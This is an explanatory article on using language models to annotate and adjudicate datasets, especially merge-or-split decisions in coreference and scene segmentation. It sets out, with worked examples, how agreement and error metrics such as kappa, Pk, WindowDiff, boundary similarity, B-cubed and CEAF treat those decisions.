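# Language Models as Annotators and Adjudicators in Dataset Construction: Merge-or-Split Decisions and Label Reliability

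## What does a language model do when it annotates or adjudicates?

Data annotation means attaching labels to items such as sentences, photographs or database records. Researchers use the labelled items to train programs or to test them. People used to do most of the careful labelling by hand. Dataset builders now give much of it to large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model can label thousands of pages quickly and cheaply.

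An annotator is a person or model that assigns labels to items from the source material. An adjudicator is a person or model that sees conflicting labels and decides the final one.

### How people make a labelled dataset

The usual annotation procedure is older than language models. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, collected the standard advice and checked how many of 591 papers introducing text datasets followed it. A project starts with a scheme, which lists the possible labels, and written guidelines for when each label applies. A small pilot shows where the guidelines are unclear. Annotators then label the material in batches, with several people labeling the same items. After each batch, the dataset's builders measure agreement and revise the guidelines if it is too low. To settle the remaining conflicts,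 they may have an expert read each disputed item, take the majority label, or use a statistical model that gives more weight to annotators with better records. Finally, they release the dataset, ideally with each annotator's own labels alongside the adjudicated ones.

Annotators have to work alone. As Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, if they discuss the hard cases, their agreement comes from the discussion, and someone with only the guidelines could not reproduce it.

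Actual practice is less rigorous than the advice. Klie and colleagues found that, among the datasets that needed adjudication, 34% used a majority vote and 14% had people decide case by case, while the method was unknown for 46%. They rated the quality management of 30% of the works as subpar.

Gold labels are made or fully checked by people, and researchers treat them as correct when scoring. Silver labels come from an automatic process without a full human check. Gold labels can still be wrong. In CoNLL-2003, a standard test of whether programs can find names in news text, an estimated 6.1% of the test labels are incorrect.

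### Why benchmark labels need more care than training labels

A model can learn from training data that contains many labelling errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to a collection of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. A model trained on this data still recognised more than 90% of the digits in a clean test set. The random labels were spread across all the digits and roughly cancelled out, while the correct labels consistently favoured the right answer. Training with this much noise did require a larger training set.

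Label errors are harder to tolerate in a benchmark, a dataset that serves as a test, because each label is the answer key to one question. If the label is wrong, a system that answers correctly is marked wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add that items with no single defensible answer may be usable for training but make poor test questions. They also report that builders rarely revisit labels after release and that later benchmarks copy them, so a mistake in an old set of school mathematics problems turns up again in newer tests.

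The harm this does varies a lot. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited two benchmarks that test whether a program can turn an English question into a database query. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples they checked in one and 62.8% in the other. After they corrected a sample of 100 examples and rescored 16 systems, some systems moved by nine places in the ranking. One rose from seventh to first as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%.

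Other audits found much more stable rankings. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten popular test sets, and correcting the labels did not change the order of the models. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which concerns photographs that earlier models had failed on, correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points but hardly changed the ranking (Kendall's tau was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings). A benchmark with bad labels may therefore put systems in roughly the right order while misstating how good each one is. Checking whether this is true of a given benchmark requires correcting some of its labels and scoring the systems again.

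### Merge-or-split decisions

Many labels rest on the question whether two things are one or two. A short invented passage is enough to show it:

> Anna locked the surgery at six and went through to the kitchen. Smith had already put the kettle on. "Sit down," he said, and the doctor sat, still in her coat. Then the telephone rang. It was Smith from the harbour office, wanting to know whether the boat was in. An hour later Smith was standing on the quay.

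A film crew would treat the walk from the surgery to the kitchen as a new scene because it has to light another room, but somebody writing a plot summary would not, because Anna's evening continues. Both would probably put a scene boundary, the point where one scene ends and the next begins, before "An hour later".

Most readers infer that "the doctor" is Anna because Anna has just locked a surgery, the pronoun "her" fits, and there is no other woman in the kitchen. A mention is a stretch of text that refers to somebody or something, and coreference is the relation between mentions that refer to the same entity. A cluster is the set of mentions or records that a dataset treats as one entity.

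The two Smiths are different people, because the man by the kettle cannot also be on the other end of the telephone. Disambiguation means deciding which entity a name refers to, and it includes joining two names for one person as well as separating people who share a name. The Smith on the quay could be either man. The harbour official fits the place and the man from the kitchen fits the story so far, so a careful reader might well refuse to choose.

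All of these are merge-or-split decisions, which determine whether two units, such as text segments, mentions or records, belong to one group or to two. A false merge puts distinct things in one group, as when an annotator treats the kitchen Smith and the telephone Smith as one man. A false split divides one thing into several, as when "Anna" and "the doctor" end up in separate clusters.

Ordinary class labels work differently. An annotator who marks film reviews as positive or negative knows the possible labels before starting, and a mistake on one review doesn't change the labels on the others.

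When an annotator groups mentions into clusters, the decisions depend on one another. The passage contains seven mentions of people, counting "he" and "her", which makes 21 pairs. Answering yes or no independently for each pair would allow more than two million combinations, but only 877 are coherent groupings. If "her" is the doctor and the doctor is Anna, then "her" is Anna, so the annotator has no separate choice to make about that pair. An annotator who has already merged the first two Smiths will not notice that the third also requires a decision.

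The number of groups is also unknown at the start. In *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation*, Gandhi and Strubell (2026) describe coreference as a task in which the annotator creates new entities while linking mentions to the ones already found. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio point out that the labels can't be listed in advance, because different texts mention different things. Their annotators drew links between mentions instead. But annotators who understand a sentence in the same way can still draw different links. In one dialogue, some linked the word "it" to "engine E2", while others linked it to an earlier pronoun that they had already linked to the same engine.

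The film crew and the writer of the summary disagree about the kitchen because their purposes require scenes divided at different levels of detail, and neither has made a mistake. Guidelines have to specify which purpose counts. Otherwise, there is no correct boundary for a human annotator or a model to find.

### The roles a model can take

In *OLAF*, a proposal for research on software, Imran and Zaman (2026) argue that a model that assigns labels is a measuring instrument, and that researchers should test it like any other instrument before relying on its readings. The tests needed depend on the model's role in the process. The table lists the main roles and their risks, using the Smiths as the example. Most of the risks come from Imran and Zaman's list.

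| Role of the model | With the Smiths | Who decides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | Reads the passage and returns a full set of clusters | The model | The provider changes the model, and nobody can reproduce the labels |
| Proposer of suggestions | Marks the Smith on the quay as the man from the kitchen and shows this to a person | The person | Anchoring, the pull of a suggestion already seen on the judgment that follows |
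| Yes-or-no filter | Answers whether two mentions could be the same man, and discards the pairs that could not | The model for discarded pairs, a person for the rest | Rare but important cases disappear before anybody sees them |
| Adjudicator | Receives the passage with conflicting sets of clusters and returns a final set | The model | It may favour labels that came from itself |
| Judge of finished answers | Grades another system's reply to the question who stood on the quay | The model | Its bias goes straight into the score |

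Labels that a model assigns alone are silver, however good they are. A model suggestion is a label that a model proposes and a human sees before deciding. It can become a gold label if the human actually checks it.

Real projects mix these roles. In *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025), one model labelled what tutors said to their pupils. A different model then received the label, the first model's reasons and the scoring rules, and either kept the label or revised it. The second model was partly a filter and partly an adjudicator, although it had only one candidate label to consider.

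*Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (Negi, Waskow and colleagues, 2026) clearly describes adjudication in the full sense. The task was to extract opinions from product reviews, each with its target, wording and sentiment. Three models annotated every text, and an adjudicating model then read the text with all three sets of labels and wrote a complete final set. A majority vote would not work here because it assumes a fixed list of labels, whereas these annotators can mark slightly different stretches of words and give three different answers that mean nearly the same thing. Clusters and scene boundaries have the same problem. Negi and colleagues chose the model that had annotated best as the adjudicator, and they acknowledge that it may favour its own earlier labels.

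A judge comes in later than the other roles, after the dataset exists and a system has answered its questions. The evaluation is circular if that system also helped make the labels or judges its own answers.

### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest way to compare two annotators is raw agreement, the share of items to which they give the same label. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances from a conversation into statements and requests for information. They agree that 20 are statements and 50 are requests, and they disagree on the other 30, so raw agreement is 0.70.

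Some of that would have happened anyway. One annotator used "statement" for 30 utterances in 100 and the other for 40, so if both had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "statement" with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and on "request" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.54. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators actually reached:

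κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, which compares observed with expected disagreement, also allows for missing labels and can weight some disagreements more heavily than others.

The correction matters most when one answer is far more common than the other, as is usually the case with merge-or-split decisions. Two mentions of people picked at random from a long novel will usually refer to different characters. Artstein describes a search for rare phrases that made up about 200 of 19,000 words. Two annotators who marked entirely different sets of 200 words would still agree on 98% of the text.

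But a low kappa or alpha can also be misleading. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students label 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks. On one task, the students agreed on 90% of the labels, but alpha was only 0.37 because positive cases were scarce. In such cases, changing a single label can shift alpha a lot, so it helps to publish both alpha and the percentage agreement. By a common convention, an alpha of 0.8 or more counts as reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions, though Klie and colleagues call such limits arbitrary. Boundaries and clusters need separate measures because it is unclear what counts as one item.

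### Agreement, consistency and correctness

Agreement means that different annotators give the same item the same label, while consistency means that one annotator gives an item the same label each time. A label is correct if it follows from applying the guidelines properly. People often report one of these as if it were another, and this mistake is especially easy to make with language models because a model can label the same text any number of times.

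*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) ran a model five times over texts that might show distorted patterns of thinking, computed Fleiss' kappa across the runs, and took the moderate to substantial values as evidence that the labels were reliable. These values show that the model is fairly consistent across runs, but five runs can't replace five annotators because they share all of the model's tendencies. Artstein similarly asks for different annotators, because one person labeling the same items twice might just remember their first answers.

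Several different models make a better panel, but they are still not independent. Gandhi and Strubell warn that models with similar training data may share biases and so agree more than they should. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), a panel of three models labelled the steps of arguments and reached an alpha of 0.71. The paper cautions that this figure reflects how consistently the models applied the scheme, which leaves open whether the labels are correct.

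The difference is serious because a model's errors can be systematic. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates systematic errors, which go the same way each time, from random ones, which vary unpredictably from item to item. Repeated runs expose random errors, and a vote among the runs removes some of them, but neither exposes or removes systematic errors. A model that always merges people with the same surname will wrongly count only one Smith in the passage on every run.

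Model labels can be checked against human labels, but a mismatch is hard to interpret. Nakamura and colleagues note that the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the guidelines may allow both answers. They gave their 14 tasks to both the students and 13 models. On the seven tasks where the students agreed best, the students' average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. Models and students also tended to have difficulty with the same texts. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of guidelines, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, which suggests that unclear instructions had caused much of the apparent error.

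That is good evidence that recent models can label about as well as attentive people given the same written rules. The students had no training for the tasks and never discussed hard cases, so a practised team would probably have done better. Each of the 14 tasks was a yes-or-no question about a single text, and none required working out how many different people were named Smith.

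## How is agreement measured when the labels are boundaries or groups?

Raw agreement and kappa require a list of items with one label from each annotator. An annotator who divides a chapter into scenes produces only a few marks in the text. A researcher can still make a list by treating every gap between two sentences as an item labeled "boundary" or "no boundary", but the results can be badly misleading.

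A chapter of 101 sentences has 100 gaps where a new scene could begin. If the gold labels start new scenes after sentences 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and a model marks each change one sentence late, a reader would call the model's labels nearly right.

The model and the gold labels differ at ten of the 100 gaps, so raw agreement is 90%. Both have boundaries at 5% of the gaps, so chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, slightly worse than random marking. Precision, the share of the model's boundaries that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct boundaries that the model found, are both zero. F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is then 0/0 and is set to zero by convention.

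A model that marks every gap gets 5% precision and 100% recall, which is better than the scores of a model whose boundaries are always slightly off. Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty (1997) used this comparison in *Text Segmentation Using Exponential Models* to argue against using precision and recall for text segmentation, since almost any user would prefer the model that is slightly off.

*Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (Fournier and Inkpen, 2012) reports that human annotators often agree that there is a boundary but disagree about exactly where it falls. These near misses, combined with the rarity of boundaries, make ordinary agreement coefficients far too low.

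### Pk and WindowDiff

Pk, which Beeferman and his colleagues developed from their 1997 proposal, gives partial credit for near misses. It is based on whether two sentences a fixed distance apart belong to the same scene, which is a simpler question than where the boundaries are.

The distance, k, is half the average length of a scene in the gold labels. The chapter has six scenes averaging about 17 sentences, so k is 8. The researcher takes sentences 1 and 9 and checks whether the gold labels put them in the same scene, then whether the model does. If the answers differ, that window counts as an error. The next window is sentences 2 and 10, and so on to the end of the chapter, for a total of 93 windows. Pk is the share of windows with an error, so a perfect score is 0.

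Each late boundary causes an error in only two windows, the one that starts on the misplaced sentence and the one that ends on it. Five late boundaries cause ten errors, so Pk is 10/93, or 0.11. If the model had marked no boundaries, each missing boundary would have caused eight errors, and Pk would have been 0.43.

Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, found several faults in Pk. It counts k windows as wrong for a missing boundary but only about half as many, on average, for a false one, because a false boundary near a true one makes fewer windows wrong. In a simulation with 1,000 segments, removing half of the boundaries gave a Pk of 0.245, while adding a false boundary to half of the segments gave 0.128. Pk also ignores how many boundaries a window contains, so an annotator who is unsure between two nearby gaps can score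 better by marking both. Marking the correct boundary and a false one e sentences away makes e windows wrong, while marking a single boundary e sentences off makes 2e wrong.

Their replacement, WindowDiff, counts the boundaries inside each window and records an error whenever the two counts differ. In the same simulation, it penalizes missing and false boundaries almost equally (0.245 and 0.240) and still gives the late model a score of 0.11.

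WindowDiff is also biased, though, because it penalizes marking too many boundaries far more than marking too few. If a model marks every gap in the chapter, each window contains eight boundaries where the gold labels have one or none, so every window is an error and the score is 1.00, the worst possible. A model that marks nothing is also useless, but it scores 0.43.

Both measures also depend heavily on k. Lowering k from 8 to 4 improves the score of the model that marks nothing from 0.43 to 0.21, even though its output is the same. Scores from texts with different scene lengths are therefore hard to compare, and a score reported without its k is incomplete.

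When two people annotate and neither set of labels is gold, k is undefined. Paval, Yamshchikov and Meißner (2025) had this problem in *ComicScene154* when they compared their scene divisions of old comics with those of other annotators. They averaged the scene lengths from both sets, which gave a k of 3. The worst human score was 0.37, for part of a romance comic, not very far from the average of 0.46 for randomly placed scenes. They looked at the annotations and found that this annotator had divided the story into much shorter scenes, but an annotator who understood the story badly could have received the same score.

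### Boundary similarity

Fournier and Inkpen instead counted the edits needed to turn one set of boundaries into the other, where an edit adds a boundary, deletes one or shifts one to the next gap. Their measure, segmentation similarity, is one minus the number of edits divided by the number of gaps. The late model needs five shifts, so it gets 1 − 5/100 = 0.95, but a model that marks nothing needs five additions and gets the same score.

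Fournier (2013), in *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance*, kept the edits and changed what they are divided by. Boundary similarity, or B, leaves out the many gaps where neither annotator marked anything. It matches up the boundaries from the two sides and averages their scores. An exact match scores 1, a boundary in the neighbouring gap scores ½, and a boundary with no partner scores 0:

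B = (exact matches + ½ × near misses) / (exact matches + near misses + boundaries with no partner)

The late model gets 2.5/5 = 0.50, and the model that marks nothing gets 0.

This change can make a dataset that seemed reliable look unreliable. Fournier recomputed the agreement of 27 English students, working in five groups, who had divided chapters of Wilkie Collins's novel *The Moonstone* by topic. With the older measure inside a kappa-like coefficient, agreement in the groups ranged from 0.83 to 0.94, which most researchers would accept without question. With B, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.40. The lower figures are more believable because some students had marked boundaries several times as often as others, and Fournier's computer-generated random segmentations also had high agreement under the older measure.

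B still requires somebody to decide how close a boundary must be to count as near. In the setting used here, only a boundary in the neighbouring gap counts. If the model were two sentences late instead of one, every boundary would become a miss plus a false boundary, and B would drop from 0.50 to 0, while Pk would rise only from 0.11 to 0.22. One more sentence is unlikely to matter that much to anybody. The builder should choose the limit to suit the dataset's purpose, before seeing any scores.

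The table applies these measures to the late model and to three others on the same chapter.

| Measure | All five, one sentence late | Three exact, two missing | Nothing marked | Every gap marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 98% | 95% | 5% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Pk (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| WindowDiff (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
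| Segmentation similarity | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Boundary similarity | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 |

The late model does better than the one that misses two scenes on Pk and WindowDiff, but worse on every other measure in the table. Either ranking can be right, depending on the task. Pevzner and Hearst point out that a search engine can tolerate boundaries a few sentences off, whereas a program that cuts a news broadcast into stories has to be exact. For questions about the plot of a novel, two missing scenes are probably worse than five late ones. None of the measures depends on what the text is about, so they penalize merging two closely related scenes as much as merging two unrelated ones.

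Most published results use the older measures. *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation*, a 2024 survey, found that Pk, WindowDiff and F1 are the most common, and that none of the recent work it covered reported Pk together with boundary similarity. Readers of those papers can't easily tell whether a good score came from placing boundaries well or from placing few of them.

In Fournier's test of three automatic segmentation programs, all three scored better on WindowDiff than a program that placed boundaries at random. But one of them, APS, found only 34% of the human boundaries, with partial credit for near misses, against 47% for the random program. Its precision was 68%, almost as good as a human annotator's 69%. APS marked few boundaries and was usually right about them. That may suit some users well, but they can only tell if they see precision and recall separately.

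### The segmentation agreement index

Each of these measures compares two sets of boundaries. Psychologists who study how people divide experience into events usually have no gold labels, so they have a group of people mark the boundaries, then measure how closely each person's boundaries match the group's.

Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*, applied the method to people and language models. Twenty people read three passages of about 1,500 words from a memoir and drew a line wherever one event ended and another began. Each person's marks became a series with one number per word, 1 if a boundary came just before the word and 0 otherwise. The segmentation agreement index is the correlation between one person's series and the average of the other 19, which is the share of those people who marked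 each place. A model's series can take the place of the person's.

Because one series contains only zeros and ones, this is a point-biserial correlation:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(n₁n₀ / n²)

M₁ is the average share of people who marked a boundary at the places where the model marks one, M₀ is the average share at all other places, and s is the standard deviation of the shares. The model marks n₁ of the n places and leaves n₀ unmarked.

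With only one human annotator to compare against, the late model gets −0.05, the same as its kappa. But suppose ten people read the chapter and, at each scene change, six mark the exact gap and four mark the next one. The late model now gets 0.52, and a model that always chooses the exact gap gets 0.82. The late model gets credit because some of the readers made the same choice, so nobody has to decide what counts as near.

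The highest and lowest possible values of the correlation r depend on how many boundaries the model marks. *Reconciling shared versus context-specific information in a neural network model* therefore scales r by these limits, and *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events*, which divides video into one-second steps, rescales r to run from 0 to 1. After the same adjustment, the late model scores 0.67 and the exact model scores 1.

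The adjustment makes people who mark many boundaries comparable with people who mark few, but it also hides how different they are. In *Coarser event segmentation and impaired temporal order memory in subclinical ADHD*, viewers of the same television episode marked from 14 to 151 boundaries. Researchers should publish these counts next to the index. The viewers also pressed the button an average of about 1.2 seconds after the typical boundary, so they are a real example of consistently late annotators. A researcher would have to correct for this delay before comparing such viewers with a model that reads a transcript.

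Habit can also produce a positive index. People tend not to press a button in the first few seconds of a video, and they rarely press it several times in quick succession, so their responses may correlate slightly even if they watched different things. To check for this, *Dynamic data visualizations as events* correlated each person's responses with the group's responses to 14 other animations, and found clearly higher agreement for the animation the person had watched. A test of a language model could use the same check, with other chapters in place of other animations.

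The group that supplies the average also matters. Panela and colleagues ran each model 20 times and computed one agreement index among the runs and another between the people and the model. Only the second is evidence of whether a model divides a story as people do.

### Four ways to score clusters

Clusters raise a different difficulty because they have no fixed positions to compare. Agreement depends on which mentions are grouped together, so it doesn't matter if a group is called "Anna" in the gold labels and "person 3" in the model's output.

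Suppose a story contains ten mentions of two people, six of one and four of the other, and two models each make one mistake in grouping them. The first model puts all ten mentions in one cluster. The second keeps the four mentions together but splits the six into two clusters of three.

The most direct measure is based on pairs of mentions. Pairwise precision is the share of pairs grouped by the model that belong together. Pairwise recall is the share of pairs belonging together that the model grouped. The true groups of six and four mentions contain 15 and 6 pairs, or 21 in total. Merging all ten mentions produces 45 pairs, so precision is 21/45, or 46.7%, recall is 100%, and F1 is 63.6%. Splitting the group of six into two groups of three leaves 3 + 3 + 6 = 12 pairs, all correct, so precision is 100%, recall is 12/21, or 57.1%, and F1 is 72.7%.

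B-cubed, which Bagga and Baldwin introduced in 1998, computes precision and recall for each mention, then averages each measure over all mentions. A mention's precision is the share of its cluster, including itself, that refers to the same person. Its recall is the share of that person's mentions that are in its cluster. After the merge, precision is 6/10 for six of the mentions and 4/10 for the other four, or 52% on average. Recall is 100%, so F1 is 68.4%. After the split, recall is 3/6 for six mentions and 1 for the other four, or 70% on average. Precision is 100%, so F1 is 82.4%.

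CEAF, from a 2005 paper by Luo, compares whole clusters. It pairs gold clusters one-to-one with the model's clusters to maximize total similarity. In the common version, CEAF-e, similarity is twice the number of mentions two clusters share, divided by the sum of their sizes. The merged cluster pairs best with the six-mention person, at 12/16 = 0.75, leaving the other person unpaired. Dividing 0.75 by the model's one cluster gives a precision of 75%, and dividing it by the two gold clusters gives a recall of 37.5%.

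The MUC metric, which Vilain and colleagues published in 1995, counts the links needed to hold a cluster together, which is n − 1 for a cluster of n mentions. If a cluster of ten mentions wrongly merges two entities, it needs nine links, and eight of them are correct.

Coreference researchers usually average three of these measures. The CoNLL score is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores from MUC, B-cubed and CEAF-e, which are based on links, mentions and entities respectively (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026). The competition reported in that paper, *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, used the CoNLL score to rank ten systems across 27 datasets.

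| Measure | Merge: precision, recall, F1 | Split: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 46.7%, 100%, 63.6% | 100%, 57.1%, 72.7% |
| MUC | 88.9%, 100%, 94.1% | 100%, 87.5%, 93.3% |
| B-cubed | 52.0%, 100%, 68.4% | 100%, 70.0%, 82.4% |
| CEAF-e | 75.0%, 37.5%, 50.0% | 55.6%, 83.3%, 66.7% |
| CoNLL average | F1 only: 70.8% | F1 only: 80.8% |

The F1 scores for the same mistake range from 50% to 94%. MUC is the only measure that scores the merge slightly higher than the split, because joining two clusters counts as one wrong link no matter how large they are. In a novel with 100 characters and ten mentions of each, putting all 1,000 mentions into one cluster would give a MUC F1 of about 95% and a B-cubed F1 of 2%.

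B-cubed has the opposite bias and gives credit for leaving mentions ungrouped. Because every mention counts as part of its own cluster, a model that groups nothing gets a B-cubed F1 of 33% on the ten mentions. It would score much higher on a text that mentions most things only once. Novák and colleagues leave single-mention clusters out of their main score.

Low precision is a sign of false merges in the other measures, but in CEAF-e it is a sign of false splits. A merge lowers CEAF-e recall more than precision, and a split does the opposite, because CEAF-e counts clusters and a merge leaves too few of them.

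The CoNLL average partly cancels these biases, but it is hard to interpret because many different mixtures of mistakes could produce the same score of 75. The ten-mention example also assumed that both models started with the right mentions. In practice, a system has to find the mentions first, and missing some lowers its score, so Novák and colleagues report a separate score for finding mentions.

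### Why merges and splits need separate figures

Merging clusters of sizes a and b creates a × b false pairs, because every mention in one is wrongly paired with every mention in the other. In the example, this gives 6 × 4 = 24 false pairs, which is the difference between the 45 pairs in the merged cluster and the 21 in the two separate clusters. Splitting a cluster into parts of sizes a and b loses a × b true pairs, here 3 × 3 = 9.

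How much a mistake lowers the pairwise score therefore depends mostly on how often the story mentions the people involved. In the Dutch novels that Novák and colleagues used, an average entity has about seven mentions, which make 21 pairs. The largest has 780, which make 303,810. Splitting that entity in half would lower a model's score more than getting hundreds of minor characters wrong.

A single F1 can therefore favour one style of annotator over another. Suppose a story mentions its heroine 50 times and her neighbour twice. A lumping annotator treats the neighbour as the heroine, which creates 100 false pairs and gives a pairwise F1 of 96%. A splitting annotator keeps the two women apart but puts ten mentions of the heroine in a separate cluster, which loses 400 true pairs and gives an F1 of 81%. The lumping annotator scores much higher, even though the neighbour no longer appears as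 a separate character in the dataset. The splitting annotator scored higher in the earlier example, where the two characters had six and four mentions.

A false merge creates a single record with the actions and relatives of two people, while a false split divides one person's information among records that may be accurate but incomplete. Which is worse depends on the benchmark's questions, and a builder can't weigh the two errors if the only figure is an average of both. A report should give at least pairwise or B-cubed precision and recall, and preferably also the number of false merges and false splits and the sizes of the clusters involved.

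The choice of measure can also change how impressive a new method looks. Fu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models*, had a model sort database records into groups. They report improvements across nine datasets of up to 150% by one measure of the resulting groups and up to 10% by another.

Errors in the gold labels can lower a system's score. Novák and colleagues' baseline system scored only 6.8 on a collection of Latin texts. The program that converted the collection had left out some of its groupings, so the gold labels contained false splits, and a system that correctly joined those mentions would have lost points for false merges. After they repaired the conversion, the score rose to 37 in a preliminary test. When false merges are unexpectedly common, reading a few of them can show whether the system or the gold labels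 are wrong.

### Why confidence intervals should resample whole documents

An annotator's score on a few texts is an estimate of how it would do on others, so the score needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the test data, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score, perhaps a thousand times. The interval is the range of the middle 95% of these scores.

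The sample should consist of whole documents. Mentions in one novel are not independent, because a model that confuses two brothers in chapter 1 will probably keep confusing them, so one mistake affects hundreds of mentions. Boundaries in one text are not independent either, since an annotator who prefers short scenes will prefer them throughout. Sampling individual mentions would also break up the clusters being scored.

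The Dutch collection has 16,995 mentions but only nine documents. Suppose a model puts 80% of the mentions in the right cluster. If the mentions were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. But it is quite possible that the model's accuracy varies from novel to novel with a standard deviation of 9 points. In that case, the standard error over nine novels is 3 points and the margin of error is at least 6. The larger margin is the relevant one for anyone who wants to use the model on a tenth novel.

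Fournier's intervals for boundary similarity treat between 738 and 1,057 pairs of boundaries per program as the sample, but all of the boundaries come from one book, *The Moonstone*. The intervals may describe the programs' performance on that book well enough, but they give little idea of how the programs would do on another.

When a researcher uses a bootstrap to compare two annotators, each resample should contain the same documents for both, so that a hard novel counts against both. With as few as nine documents, even a correct bootstrap gives only a rough estimate of uncertainty, so the researcher should also publish the score for each document.

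## Can a model tell where one scene ends and the next begins?

Scoring a model's scene boundaries requires a definition of a scene, and there are several. *Detecting Scenes in Fiction* (Zehe, Konle and colleagues, 2021) gives a detailed one for novels. In a scene, the place and the group of characters stay the same, the narration follows one action, and the events take about as long to happen as to tell. A large enough change in any of these starts a new scene. Passages that cover weeks in a few lines are called "non-scenes".

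How large a change must be to start a new scene depends on the story. If a novel follows its hero hour by hour, a jump to the next day probably starts a new scene, but in a novel that moves from day to day it probably doesn't. Characters who walk from a hotel corridor into the breakfast room stay in the same scene, because both rooms belong to the hotel. When the signs conflict, a change of action matters most, followed by characters, time and place. Annotators can also imagine the passage as a film and ask where a fade-out would fit.

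Other researchers chose simpler rules to suit their purposes. Labatut (2022), in *Complex Network Analysis of a Graphic Novel*, wanted to map who interacts with whom in the comic series *Thorgal*. He started a new scene whenever somebody joined or left the group or the story skipped some time, and he ignored place because characters can watch or attack one another from a distance. Yeh, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Story Ribbons*, used a model to draw diagrams of novels and plays, and their literary scholars chose to divide scenes by changes of location.

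These rules divide the story of Anna and the Smiths differently. Zehe and her colleagues' guidelines would probably give one boundary, before "An hour later". A strict location rule adds a second at the kitchen door. Labatut's rule gives three, one when Smith joins Anna in the kitchen, one when another Smith joins by telephone, and one when an hour passes.

### How far people agree

Even annotators with the same guidelines divide stories differently. For the 2021 dataset, two annotators independently marked the scenes in 15 German dime novels, and a third person decided the gold labels. The researchers measured agreement with gamma, which pairs up the two annotators' scenes to minimise disagreement. A gamma of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gamma averaged 0.7 and ranged from 0.57 to 0.83 across the novels.

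Zehe, Fischer and Hotho (2025), in *Assessing the State of the Art in Scene Segmentation*, extended the collection to 41 texts and reported a gamma of 0.83 for the new ones. When they recomputed the older figure with a publicly available program by other developers, it fell from 0.7 to 0.61. The labels had not changed, so small differences in gamma between projects mean little.

The difference is larger for English novels. In *Rethinking Scene Segmentation*, Guhr, Mao and Lin (2025) applied the German guidelines to American romance novels and got gammas between 0.31 and 0.53. Some annotators preferred long scenes and others short ones, and a third annotator compromised between the two to produce the gold labels. A model that matched either annotator perfectly would have lost points against those labels.

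Comics and films offer fewer places to put a scene boundary. A comic scene can only begin at a new panel, and a film scene can only begin at a new shot, which is a continuous run of images from one camera position. *MovieNet* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes shot detection as a solved problem, so its annotators only had to decide which neighbouring shots belonged together. They identified 42,000 scenes.

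Fixed positions prevent many near misses, but they don't determine how long a scene should be. Paval and colleagues had six testers re-annotate a third of ComicScene154, which contains 34 comic stories. The average Pk, an error score, was 0.17 against the builders' labels and 0.21 between testers, far lower than the 0.46 for random scenes. People clearly share an idea of what a scene is in comics, although one tester preferred much shorter scenes.

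### GPT-3 and GPT-4 against human readers

The first tests of large language models came from psychology, where researchers ask people to divide a story into "events" and usually let them decide what counts as one. Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, told GPT-3 to copy a story word for word and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They compared these line breaks with button presses from people who had listened to the same story, and defined consensus boundaries as the moments when unusually many listeners pressed the button.

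| Story | Consensus of listeners | Average listener | GPT-3 | GPT-3, asked for "long" events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pieman" | 19 | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| "Monkey in the Middle" | 43 | 122 | 88 | 59 |
| "Tunnel Under the World" | 30 | 73 | 139 | 76 |

The figure of 122 is the sum of the averages of four groups, each of which marked a quarter of the story. The "Pieman" figures come from the listeners' first hearing.

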